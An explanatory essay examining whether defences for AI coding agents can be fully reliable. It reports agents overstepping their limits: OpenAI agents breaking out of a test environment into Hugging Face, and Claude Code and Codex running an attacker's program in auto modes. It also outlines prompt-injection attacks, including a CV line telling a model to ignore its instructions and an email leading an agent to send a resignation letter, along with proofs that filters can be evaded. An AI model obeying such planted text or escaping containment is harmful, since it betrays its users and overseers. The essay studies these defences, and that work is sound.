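# Can any defence for AI agents be fully reliable? The claim of unmitigable code-execution pathways and its consequences for policy

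## How AI agents come to run code, and what protects them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can run a command, edit a file or send a message. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, defined an agent in a September 2025 blog post as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, often work on a programmer's own computer and can run almost anything the programmer could. People want them for that ability, but it also means that an outsider who can get text in front of the agent may be able to make it run a program of their choosing on the machine. Security engineers call this arbitrary code execution, or remote code execution when the attacker does it from a distance. Developers have several kinds of safeguard against it, but people in the field disagree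 about whether any of them can prevent it completely. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, argued in July 2026 that the existing ones cannot.

### One trip round the loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or start a program by itself. Separate software, called the harness, does those things when the model outputs instructions to do so. An agent is the model and the harness together. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as hybrids of AI models and traditional software. It sorts their tools into retrieval tools, which fetch information, and execution tools, which change something.

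Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, explains the cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Suppose a programmer asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to its readers. The harness assembles a long prompt containing standing instructions, a description of each available tool, a note on which folders and networks the agent may use, some facts about the computer and, at the end, the programmer's request. The model receives this prompt as tokens, which are numbered fragments of text, and produces new tokens that form either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call.

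In Bolin's example, the model first generates a tool call to run a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the resulting text to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The model might then generate a tool call to edit the file, and the harness makes the edit and appends the result. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message telling the user that the diagram is in place, and the harness returns control to the user.

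An agent can make hundreds of tool calls before its final message. The programmer typed one sentence, but by the end most of the text the model is working from may have come from files, web pages and the output of other programs. When a conversation outgrows the amount of text a model can handle at once, the harness replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that this can lose detailed instructions from early in a session.

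A model's misreading becomes a security problem when the harness acts on the resulting output and changes something on the machine. Until then, the output is only text, and the harness could still block it.

### Why not simply withhold commands?

An agent that could not run commands would be much safer but also much less useful. Anthropic gives the example of a routine request, "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the project's tests to see which ones fail, reads the error messages, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The first and last steps involve running a program. Without those steps, the model could still propose a fix but could not check whether it works, and the programmer would have to go back to copying text between windows.

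It is hard to give an agent only limited power to run commands. One of the tools Bolin describes can only fetch a weather forecast. The shell tool, however, takes a command as its input, and a command can start any program on the computer, so permission to use this tool comes close to permission to do whatever the user's account can do. Restricting the agent to a short list of approved commands helps less than one might hope, because even a command that runs a project's tests runs code in the project, whoever wrote it.

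### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an outsider that a model is given as material for its task but treats as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a harmless example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A recruiter's system instructs a model to assess whether each candidate's CV meets the job's requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model follows that instruction, the candidate gets an interview even if the CV doesn't meet the requirements.

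The candidate only wrote a document, which the recruiter's system then fetched, so security researchers call this the indirect form of the attack. In the direct form, the attacker's words are part of the user's own input.

The CV is an example of untrusted content, which is anything an agent reads that its user or operator did not write or vouch for. For a coding agent, this is a very large category that includes web pages, bug reports, and other people's software and its documentation. If the project in Bolin's example had come from a stranger, the README would be untrusted too, and the harness would have placed it in the same prompt as the programmer's request.

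What an injection can achieve depends on what the model's output controls. The recruiter's system only produces a score, so the worst result is a wasted interview. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that an injection that makes a chatbot produce misleading text can make an agent with tools run unauthorised code. David C suggests estimating the stakes by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and asking what the worst result would be. For an agent with a shell tool, it would be arbitrary code execution.

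### Protection against whom?

A defence can only be judged against a threat model, which states what the attacker can do and what must be protected. In their survey, Kim and colleagues sort attackers by how much access they have to the agent. An external attacker cannot interact with the agent and can only plant material that it may later retrieve. A user-level attacker can write some or all of the agent's input, and an internal attacker can tamper with the model or its stored memory. The external attacker is the weakest of the three, and Kim and colleagues consider it highly realistic. The argument over agents and code execution is mostly about this kind of attacker.

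Even an external attacker does not always need prompt injection. Kim and colleagues list malicious data as a separate route. For example, an agent can run an attacker's code by installing a software package it doesn't know is harmful. The agent has followed no planted instruction, so a perfect detector of injected instructions would miss the attack.

What needs protecting also varies, sometimes between products built on the same model. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) explains that the company's chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers. The main risk there is that one customer's code might reach the company's infrastructure or another customer's data. Claude Code runs on the user's machine, so the user's files, commands and network connection are at risk. Anthropic also plans for careless or malicious users, and for a model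 that takes a harmful action nobody asked for.

An impermeable layer is a safeguard that no attack *within a stated threat model* can pass. A barrier might stop everyone who can only publish web pages but fail against someone who can change the agent's settings. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a layer and still disagree about whether it is impermeable, because they have different attackers in mind.

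### Five places to put a defence

Protection starts with the model's training. Developers train models to give priority to the most trusted source when instructions conflict, and OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) introduces a set of training data for that purpose. This training influences what an agent tends to do but, as Anthropic points out, does not limit what it is able to do.

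The next defence is the classifier, a model that labels content or actions as safe or unsafe. One classifier can scan material before it enters the prompt, and another can check a tool call before the harness runs it. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* describes monitoring that blocks suspected attacks as they happen. A classifier can miss an attack or block legitimate work.

Human approval, like the second kind of classifier, comes between the request and the action. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness shows the user each file edit or shell command and waits for approval. The protection is limited by the person's understanding and attention. Anthropic expects a programmer to be able to judge a shell command, but does not expect this of office workers in general.

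A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach. If the other checks let a harmful command through, the command still runs, but it can steal or damage less. A sandbox may not cover every tool an agent uses. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies to the shell tool that comes with Codex, while tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits.

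The last place is the design of the whole system, where the developer chooses which tools the agent gets and which of its parts process untrusted content. For instance, a developer might give one component strangers' documents but no tools, and give the tools to another component that never receives the raw documents. This division can be a deterministic safeguard, a rule that ordinary software enforces in the same way whatever the model outputs. A sandbox's limits are deterministic in the same sense.

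Most developers combine several of these, which security engineers call defence in depth. If two layers each miss one attack in ten, together they should miss one in a hundred, but only if they fail independently. A passage that misleads the main model may well also mislead a classifier built on a similar model. Layers can also interfere with each other. Kim and colleagues give the example of a filter that cleans up incoming text and also removes safety instructions that a later check relied on.

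### Eliminating, reducing and containing

The five layers do different jobs, and calling them all "mitigations" causes a good deal of confusion. NIST, the US standards agency, set out an order of preference in *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022). Engineers should first try to choose a design that does not have the weakness. If they cannot, they should alter the design so that losses become rarer or smaller, and then add protective features. Warnings come next. Procedures and training come last, and NIST advises against relying on them alone. An approval prompt looks most like a warning, which NIST considers worth having only if the person who receives it can respond properly.

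When a coding agent reads a stranger's project, removing every tool that can start a program eliminates the route from the stranger's text to code execution through that agent, but the agent can then no longer run tests. Training, classifiers and human approval leave the route in place but make an attack less likely to succeed. A sandbox does little to prevent an attack from succeeding, but it limits the damage.

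The same measure can eliminate the danger of one loss and only limit the damage from another. If a password never enters the sandbox, no program inside can steal it from there. The files the agent is working on have to be inside, so a program there can still damage them, and the sandbox only keeps the damage from spreading.

NIST's *residual risk* entry defines the term as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". This risk depends on how likely a failure is and how much harm it could do, which Anthropic calls the "blast radius". A failure rate quoted for a single attempt can mislead. If a hypothetical defence fails on average once in a thousand tries, an attacker who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once. When an attacker can retry with almost no effort, a low failure rate alone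 gives little assurance, and the size of the blast radius matters more.

Conventional security engineering does not require zero residual risk. By NIST's definition, a system is adequately secure if it meets a minimum tolerable level of security and is as secure as reasonably practicable, meaning that any further gain would require a disproportionate sacrifice of money, time or function. NIST adds that observation can show that a system is insecure but not that an arbitrary system is secure. A long run of failed attacks is therefore evidence of low risk but not proof that a layer is impermeable, which would require an argument from the design. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for systems that cannot tolerate even a small residual risk.

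## AI Now's claim that some pathways cannot be mitigated

On 8 July 2026 the AI Now Institute published an attack called Friendly Fire, by Boyan Milanov, a senior research scientist there, and Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist. They studied the use of coding agents to check other people's software for security holes, which Anthropic and OpenAI both advertise. They argue that the access an agent needs for this job, combined with inadequate AI safeguards, is enough to open "unmitigable pathways to arbitrary code execution that will invariably subsist". They add that sandboxes "can not be relied on as an impermeable security layer".

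The remark about sandboxes is the more modest of the two because it is true if sandboxes sometimes fail. The word "invariably" makes the other remark a prediction, and a successful attack is not enough to support it.

### What the demonstration covered

Milanov and Khlaaf added hostile material to a public software library, then asked Claude Code and Codex to check the library's security. Both agents ran the attacker's program on the machine they were working on. Claude Code did so with three Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8), and Codex did so with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

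The attacker in this threat model can change a library that somebody else will review, but has no access to the user's machine, settings or model. Milanov and Khlaaf describe two ways this can happen. A library's own maintainer can plant the attack, as the maintainer of a testing tool called jqwik did in 2026 with an instruction telling coding agents to delete code. Claude Code caught that instruction, but other agents did not. Alternatively, an intruder can tamper with a library that many other projects download automatically, as happened to PyTorch Lightning, a tool for training neural networks. Some companies may want an agent to check each update for such tampering, and the check itself would set off the attack.

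Both agents were in a mode (Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's auto-review) in which an AI reviewer approves commands it judges safe and only the rest can reach the user. Users had to switch this mode on (The Hacker News, 2026), so in July the attack did not threaten people who had kept the default settings. But from 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

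The Hacker News also reported that no sandbox stood between the command and the machine. However, Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox, and the reviewer rules only on requests to leave it, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. If the attacker's program reached the host machine, the reviewer presumably let it out. The sandbox would then have worked as designed without protecting the machine.

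Milanov and Khlaaf stopped once their program ran. They did not try to escape from a sandbox, gain administrator rights or move on to other machines, and nobody had reported a real attacker using the method. They also gave no success rate, which matters because language models can behave differently from run to run. The AI Now Institute states only that the researchers repeated the attacks "numerous times, with success", which could mean nine runs in ten or a much smaller share.

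For some purposes the missing success rate does not matter, because one success is enough to show that a layer can be breached. It also matters that Milanov and Khlaaf developed the attack on Sonnet 4.6 and used it unchanged on the other three models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 detected something out of place in the library but still ran the program.

### The argument from one attack to all future ones

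To get from this result to "invariably", Milanov and Khlaaf need an argument. They do not set it out in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

- Language models cannot reliably separate the data they read from the instructions they should follow.
- AI safeguards work by matching patterns, and an attacker can write the same harmful program in endlessly many ways.
- Sandboxes have flaws, and a program that is already running inside one can look for them.
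- Human approval is unreliable, and it defeats the purpose of automation.
- Taking away the agent's ability to run commands also takes away much of what makes it useful.

The claim about data and instructions has wide support. Eljan Mahammadli, head of AI provenance at the company Polygraf AI, accepts it in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, and calls the problem "a property of how these systems handle language". If the claim is right, some text will always be able to mislead the model, but how much harm a misled model can do depends on the software around it.

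The point about patterns is weaker than it looks, because a check can catch infinitely many variants if they share a feature. Looking at the last digit, for example, identifies every even number. Milanov and Khlaaf must also claim that harmful programs have no common feature that a classifier could check without also blocking legitimate work. This is plausible, since a command that deletes a folder is routine cleaning in one project and a disaster in another, and the command alone does not show which. But safeguards do not always have to recognise harm. For example, an agent that has no tool for starting programs will not start any of the variants.

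On sandboxes, the AI Now Institute cites two flaws that researchers had found in Claude Code's sandbox earlier in the year. It says only that sandboxes "may themselves be vulnerable" and that running code inside one "may allow attackers to escape". A premise worded with "may" does not support a conclusion worded with "will invariably". Khlaaf's later remarks don't settle how strong the premise is meant to be. In July she told TIME that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure", a comment that the AI Now Institute lists among its press coverage. But in an interview that the institute has posted, she said that "very basic engineering practices" could have "perfectly prevented" an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. The two remarks are compatible if sandboxes fail mainly because people build or configure them badly. The premise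 would then describe current practice, which can improve. Current practice does seem to be in some trouble. *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026) reported in October that the security industry was looking beyond traditional sandboxes after a growing number of incidents.

The objection to human approval is that it is both unreliable and impractical. On reliability, Milanov and Khlaaf cite research on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, and note that Anthropic itself writes of "prompt fatigue". They add that staff without security training would not recognise the signs of this attack even if they were paying attention. They consider approval impractical because asking before every action requires an operator who is always present, and few people would buy an autonomous agent on those terms. That is true, but it does not make approval ineffective.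 A power company that paid a competent engineer to read every command would be safer, though it would lose most of the time the agent saves.

The premise about lost usefulness is also about what developers would give up. It gives a reason why they will not remove the ability to run commands, but doesn't show that they can't.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if all five premises are true and each layer has some attack that gets past it, it does not follow that any single attack gets past them all, which the conclusion requires. Every attack that gets past one layer might be stopped by another. For instance, a program that can break out of a sandbox might look suspicious enough for the classifier to stop it.

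Milanov and Khlaaf have a good answer to this, although they do not present it as one. The attacker does not need to beat all the layers with the same text. Once a harmless-looking program is running, it no longer depends on the agent and can attack the sandbox by conventional means. If the sandbox allows internet access, the program could even fetch the suspicious part after the classifier has done its job. This makes the layers much less independent than their number would suggest.

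But the answer depends almost entirely on the sandbox. If the sandbox works, the attacker's code runs only where it may do little damage. The phrase "arbitrary code execution" covers both this case and the much worse one in which the code runs on a computer that stores passwords. For an agent whose job includes running strangers' programs, code execution in a sandbox isn't a failure, because the user asked for it.

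The five premises also leave out the option of dividing an agent so that the part that reads a stranger's code cannot run commands. Mahammadli disagrees with AI Now on this point. He blames a common but flawed set-up in which one process can read untrusted data, run commands and access a sensitive environment, with only a safety classifier as a guardrail. He therefore rejects the suggestion that the attack undermines the use of AI for defence in general.

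The two sides are closer than this suggests. The AI Now Institute advises against giving untrusted data to an agent "as long as" it can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical environments, so it too advises keeping these powers apart. But AI Now also extends the warning to agents whose output informs security decisions, which would exclude a reviewer that can only write a report. There may be good reasons to exclude one, since a hostile library could cause it to report no problems, but an attacker who did this would not have run any code.

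### Three meanings of "unmitigable"

Milanov and Khlaaf cannot mean "unmitigable" in the ordinary sense, that nothing can make the problem less severe, because they write that they published quickly so that users could "swiftly deploy mitigations where possible". Three other readings are more plausible, though some have much stronger evidence than others.

One reading of the claim is that no existing layer of defence eliminates the pathway. The demonstration supports this reading, but only for the layers it tested. Neither the models' training nor automated approval prevented the attack in the versions of two leading products that were current in July 2026. For human approval and sandboxes, AI Now relies on other people's findings. The institute's policy summary makes a stronger claim than its technical report, saying that any existing mitigations that safety engineers commonly deploy "will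 fail to protect against this attack". Milanov and Khlaaf have not shown this, because they did not run the attack against an engineer who was reading each command or try to escape a properly closed sandbox.

Another reading is that nobody could eliminate the pathway even in principle. Some of the report's language supports this reading, such as its stated belief that variations of the attack "may always exist to enable a successful attack for any model". However many attacks succeed, they do not prove that a system can never be made secure. The best evidence is that the same attack worked on four models. Roey Eliyahu, chief executive of the security company Salt Security, called this "a structural property of how these agents work" in ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you*. The result does make a quirk of one model an unlikely explanation, but all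 four are large language models of the same generation, and models from two competing companies can share a weakness that a later method removes. Only an argument about how such models work could show that the weakness is permanent.

Even the report's strongest claims are conditional. Milanov and Khlaaf write that agents will continue to pose a serious threat "given continued reliance on" AI-based pattern-matching, and the policy summary limits its claim to "the current design of LLMs". These conditions make the claim much more defensible, and less dramatic, than "invariably" suggests.

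The last reading, that nobody can reduce the risk to a tolerable level, matters most for policy. It does not follow from either of the others, since a residual risk can be tolerable. To judge whether this risk is tolerable, a buyer would need to know how often the attack succeeds, how much damage it does and how much risk the setting allows. AI Now gives no success rate. The damage depends on the machine, which could be a disposable one with no passwords on it or one that controls a power station. So the demonstration does not show that the risk is intolerable in general.

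It doesn't show that the risk is tolerable either, which matters in the safety-critical settings that concern AI Now most. A power station operator could reasonably hold the vendor responsible for producing the missing number, and refuse to use the agent until it does.

### Replies and later tests

ITPro asked Anthropic and OpenAI for comment and had received no answer when it published. Milanov and Khlaaf had also told both companies about the attack, although it fell outside the companies' disclosure policies. Neither company appears to have replied publicly to AI Now since then, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the demonstration on newer versions.

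OpenAI had in effect conceded part of the point in April, ten weeks before the attack became public, when Trębacz and colleagues warned that users should not treat auto-review as "a guarantee of security". OpenAI's own testers had already misled it into approving commands, and the company did not expect systems of this kind ever to provide deterministic guarantees. OpenAI did claim a low failure rate. In tests, auto-review refused 99.3 per cent of synthetic prompt injections aimed at code execution, theft of secrets or uploading data. AI Now's result is consistent with that figure, since it may have found one of the rare failures or a kind of attack that the synthetic set did not contain.

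Anthropic has sounded more confident than AI Now, but both could be right. At a conference in the summer, Cat Wu of Anthropic said that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison (2026) reported the remark in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* and asked for more independent confirmation. Wu went on to compare auto mode with the average human reviewer and said that the risks were far lower, which is a claim about reducing risk. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, accepts that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". AI Now's claim, on its best-supported reading, is that the present layers do not eliminate the pathway.

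The same August article contains the nearest thing to a retest, though it does not mention AI Now. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on newer versions of both products. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83 per cent) succeeded.

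Zero is an impressive result, but it does not rule out a low failure rate. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true rate would be below about 0.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But ten repeats of one scenario are hardly independent. If repeats always went the same way, the test would effectively contain only 72 attempts, and the bound would be about 4 per cent. Both figures apply only to attacks like those in the test, which Trajectory Labs had optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The attackers also had different goals from AI Now's. They sought sensitive data, money or login details, and worked through a browser connection.

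Both studies tested Sonnet 5, using slightly different versions of Claude Code. The model ran AI Now's program in one study and resisted every attack in the other. The software may have improved between the two, or AI Now may have found a kind of attack that the other test did not include. There is no way to tell without repeating the original demonstration.

On 26 August Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who specialises in prompt injection, published a different attack, which got Claude Code to run an attacker's program with Opus 5, one of the newer models, in auto mode. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the attack worked in three of five runs, and two configurations of a variant worked in three of five and four of five. Rehberger cautioned that these samples were too small to give a general success rate. Three successes in five are compatible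 with a true rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent. Still, the result shows that the zero in Anthropic's test does not hold for all attacks on auto mode.

Rehberger advised running unattended agents inside a sandbox or virtual machine, with restricted network access and no access to credentials. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agreed and called a sandbox the only safe way to run agents that might attract an attacker. Both therefore share AI Now's distrust of AI reviewers, but they recommend relying on the sandbox layer, which AI Now considers inadequate.

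Willison later added a correction that complicates AI Now's diagnosis. A reader had pointed out that Rehberger's attack was not really prompt injection, because the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. The agent ran the attacker's program by mistake while doing its own task. Even a model that could separate data from instructions perfectly might still have run that program, which suggests that AI Now's conclusion may hold even if its first premise is wrong.

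## Whether the weakness is built into language models: the NCSC's diagnosis and the formal proofs

The best-known argument that prompt injection may never have a complete fix comes from the NCSC, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In December 2025, the NCSC's David C argued that a language model has no internal boundary between the instructions it should follow and the text it should only process. Several research groups have also published mathematical proofs that certain defences cannot be perfect. Each proof covers a particular kind of defence and relies on assumptions that real agents often don't meet.

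### How databases got their boundary

David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, which was for years one of the most damaging attacks on websites. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a library's website lets visitors search for an author. If the programmer was careless, the site puts the visitor's text between two quotation marks in an SQL command and sends the command to the database. A search for O'Brien then fails because the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and "Brien" as part of the command. An attacker can deliberately exploit the same flaw to read or change the database's contents.

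Parameterised queries solve this problem. The program sends the command with a gap where the author's name will go, and the database works out what the command does while the gap is still empty. It then fills in the name as a value to search for. The database therefore treats O'Brien, and anything an attacker types, as just a name. No wording can get round this, because the visitor's text never reaches the part of the database that interprets commands.

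*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes how the telephone network once needed the same fix. Control signals travelled on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the phone company's switches. In the 1980s a new standard moved the control signals to a separate channel, which stopped callers from operating the switches by whistling.

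SQL injection took a long time to fade, even though parameterised queries could prevent it. It appeared in the 1990s and peaked around 2010. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of that period. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software. There may be no equivalent of the parameterised query for them to adopt afterwards.

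### Only the next token

The model receives its standing instructions, the user's request and any untrusted content as one sequence of tokens, from which it computes how likely each possible next token is. Nothing in this process corresponds to the gap in the database command. The harness can put labels around a stranger's web page to mark it as data, but the labels are tokens too, and training only makes the model more likely to treat the page as they indicate. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers such labels useful but adds that "they do not create a hard security boundary". Their effect may even be small, since Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking mainly by the style of the text.

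David C accepts that detectors, training and labels can make attacks harder. But he thinks they all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not make one. He is most wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword them.

David C would prefer developers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. For example, an employee who is not allowed to open the payroll file might ask an office print server, which can read every file, to print it. The usual fix is for the server to check the employee's permissions before using its own. This works because the server can identify the account that sent the request. A language model receives the user's request and a stranger's web page as a single sequence,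 and has to infer from the text whose request it is carrying out. He therefore advises developers to assume that the model will sometimes get this wrong, and to limit the consequences with deterministic safeguards.

His post is inconsistent about how strong the claim is. He writes that the risk "can't be mitigated", but elsewhere sees only "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate it properly. In an earlier warning, which The Record also covered, the NCSC said only that "research is suggesting" that models inherently cannot tell instructions from data. The more cautious versions are easier to defend. An ordinary computer also stores programs and data as the same kind of bytes in the same memory, yet engineers added a boundary between them. David C mentions processors that tag memory by its purpose and enforce the tags. Models have no such boundary now because they work on undifferentiated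 tokens, but this doesn't prove that nobody could build one.

It would be harder to build than the database's boundary, however, because an agent needs some of the data it reads to change what it does. When it is fixing failing tests, for example, its next step has to depend on the error messages. A parameterised query can block all such influence because a library database never needs an author's name to change what a command does.

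Two weeks after the NCSC's post, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) similarly concluded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". The company was announcing better defences for an agent that works in the user's web browser. It had trained a model to invent prompt injections. In one demonstration, the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI retrained the agent against such attacks and was still optimistic about reducing the risk in practice.

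This is a notable admission from a company that sells the product, though it also lowers customers' expectations, which may suit OpenAI. The company gives little argument for it. It compares prompt injection with online scams, which suggests a different cause from the one the NCSC identified. People who fall for a scam usually know the difference between reading an email and taking orders from it, but they believe something false. If agents fail in the same way, a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not be enough to protect them.

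### Filters cheaper than the model

A filter that screens every prompt before it reaches the model must use little compute, or it adds too much to the cost of running the model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that an attacker can exploit this limit for some models. They were considering people who want harmful answers from a model, but much the same limit applies to a classifier that screens web pages for an agent.

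Their proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but slow to solve. In the classic version, the setter picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes only their product, n. The puzzle is to square a given number t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. As far as anyone knows, a solver who has only n must do all t squarings one after another, so extra computers do not help. The setter can take a shortcut because they know p and q.

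For example, if p = 7 and q = 11, then n = 77. Squaring 2 ten times, and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. The setter instead divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then computes 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and billions of squarings, the setter's shortcut is still fast, while repeated squaring takes about as long as the setter chose.

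In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request behind such a puzzle and hides it in a prompt that looks innocent. The model has time to solve the puzzle, recover the request and carry it out. A filter that runs significantly faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one. Ball and colleagues assume that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide the attacker's prompt among them, and that the filter lacks full access to the model's internals. They prove that, for any such source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some attacker against which every filter of this kind fails.

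The theorem does not apply to every model, and there is no evidence that any commercial model solves puzzles hidden in its prompts. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct "may exhibit contrived behavior", but argue that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. In 2016, a thief took more than $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, through a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. That is a good reason not to trust filters that use little computing power too much, but it doesn't show that they fail on the models people use.

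This theorem does not cover a filter with as much computing time as the model. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone who had such a filter would not simply use it in place of the model. For agents, a reasonable answer is that a reviewer that can only approve or reject commands does a different job. Other theorems in their paper cover more powerful filters, but under stranger assumptions. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, no filter with a practical running time can detect the attack, but the model is then in effect working for the attacker. Filters on the model's output can also fail, even when they run for longer than the model, if the harm in an answer is too hard to compute. The proof uses a measure of harm designed to have this property.

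Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot make it safe. However, they prove only that such filters cannot protect every possible model, which leaves open whether a filter can protect a particular one.

### Wrappers that rewrite prompts

Some defences try to repair a dangerous prompt instead of detecting it. Software around the model, which Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, call a wrapper, rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. They proved that no wrapper can combine three attractive properties:

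- Continuity: similar prompts lead to similar rewritten prompts.
- Utility preservation: a prompt that is already safe passes through unchanged.
- Completeness: every prompt is safe by the time it reaches the model.

A prompt counts as safe if it scores below some threshold on a scale of how badly the model would misbehave. In the simplest case, prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, each prompt's score is its position, and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper has to leave every safe prompt unchanged, including those at 0.49 and 0.499. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the wrapper is not complete. The general theorem replaces the line with any space of prompts that is in one piece and contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

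Bhatt and colleagues themselves give an easy way around the proof, a wrapper that leaves everything below 0.5 unchanged and moves everything else to 0. This wrapper preserves utility and is complete. It isn't continuous, because it jumps at the threshold, but any filter that replaces a suspicious prompt with a refusal also jumps, and developers seem to have little reason to object to that.

A single prompt exactly at the threshold may also do no harm. Bhatt and colleagues therefore add a stronger theorem for wrappers that move nearby prompts by similar amounts. If misbehaviour rises steeply enough on the unsafe side of the threshold, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe. The condition is G > ℓ(K + 1), where G is how steeply the score rises, K limits how far the wrapper can pull neighbouring prompts apart, and ℓ is how fast the score changes in the direction the wrapper moves them. They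 tested this using a wrapper built to meet the condition and a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour with 82 filled cells. Under the theorem, three cells had to stay unsafe. All three did, as did 65 others that the theorem did not cover.

Real prompts are strings of tokens and do not form a continuous space. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove a weaker result, that a complete, utility-preserving wrapper must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. A filter that replaces every attack with the same harmless text does this by design. The model then receives no sign of the attack, so any logging of attacks has to happen before the filter rewrites the prompt.

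A computer has checked the proofs, about 360 theorems in all, so the mathematics is not in doubt, but the theorems cover very little of what protects an agent in practice. Bhatt and colleagues exclude training, changes to the model's architecture, hard blocklists, discrete classifiers, output filters, human review, and systems that can reject a prompt. Yet their introduction counts classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the wrappers, which is hard to reconcile with excluding discrete classifiers. They also report that the theorems do not apply to GPT-5 Mini at a threshold of 0.5, because its worst score on their map equalled the threshold but did not exceed it.

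### Claims the agent cannot check

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) think that looking for instructions hidden in data misses much of the problem. In one example, an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. This statement isn't an instruction, but if it is false, the email is an attack. If it is true, the agent should go ahead. A defence that stops outside text from influencing the agent would block the honest request as well as the fraudulent one.

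Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what authority it is shared. A doctor may send a patient's records to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions. An attacker can lie about any of these five factors, most simply by claiming authority that nobody gave them.

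Their theorem compares two situations in which everything the agent can observe is the same, including its memory and the results of any checks. In one the request is genuine, and in the other an attacker has forged it. Because the agent observes the same thing in both, it acts with the same probability, p, in both. It therefore wrongly acts on the forgery with probability p and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − p. These two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more.

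Suppose 100 refund requests arrive that all look alike, but 95 are genuine and 5 are forged. Paying every request means paying the 5 forgeries, and refusing every request means refusing the 95 genuine ones. Tossing a coin for each request would, on average, pay 2.5 forgeries and refuse 47.5 genuine requests. A more intelligent model could not do better, because nothing in the requests distinguishes the forged ones from the genuine ones.

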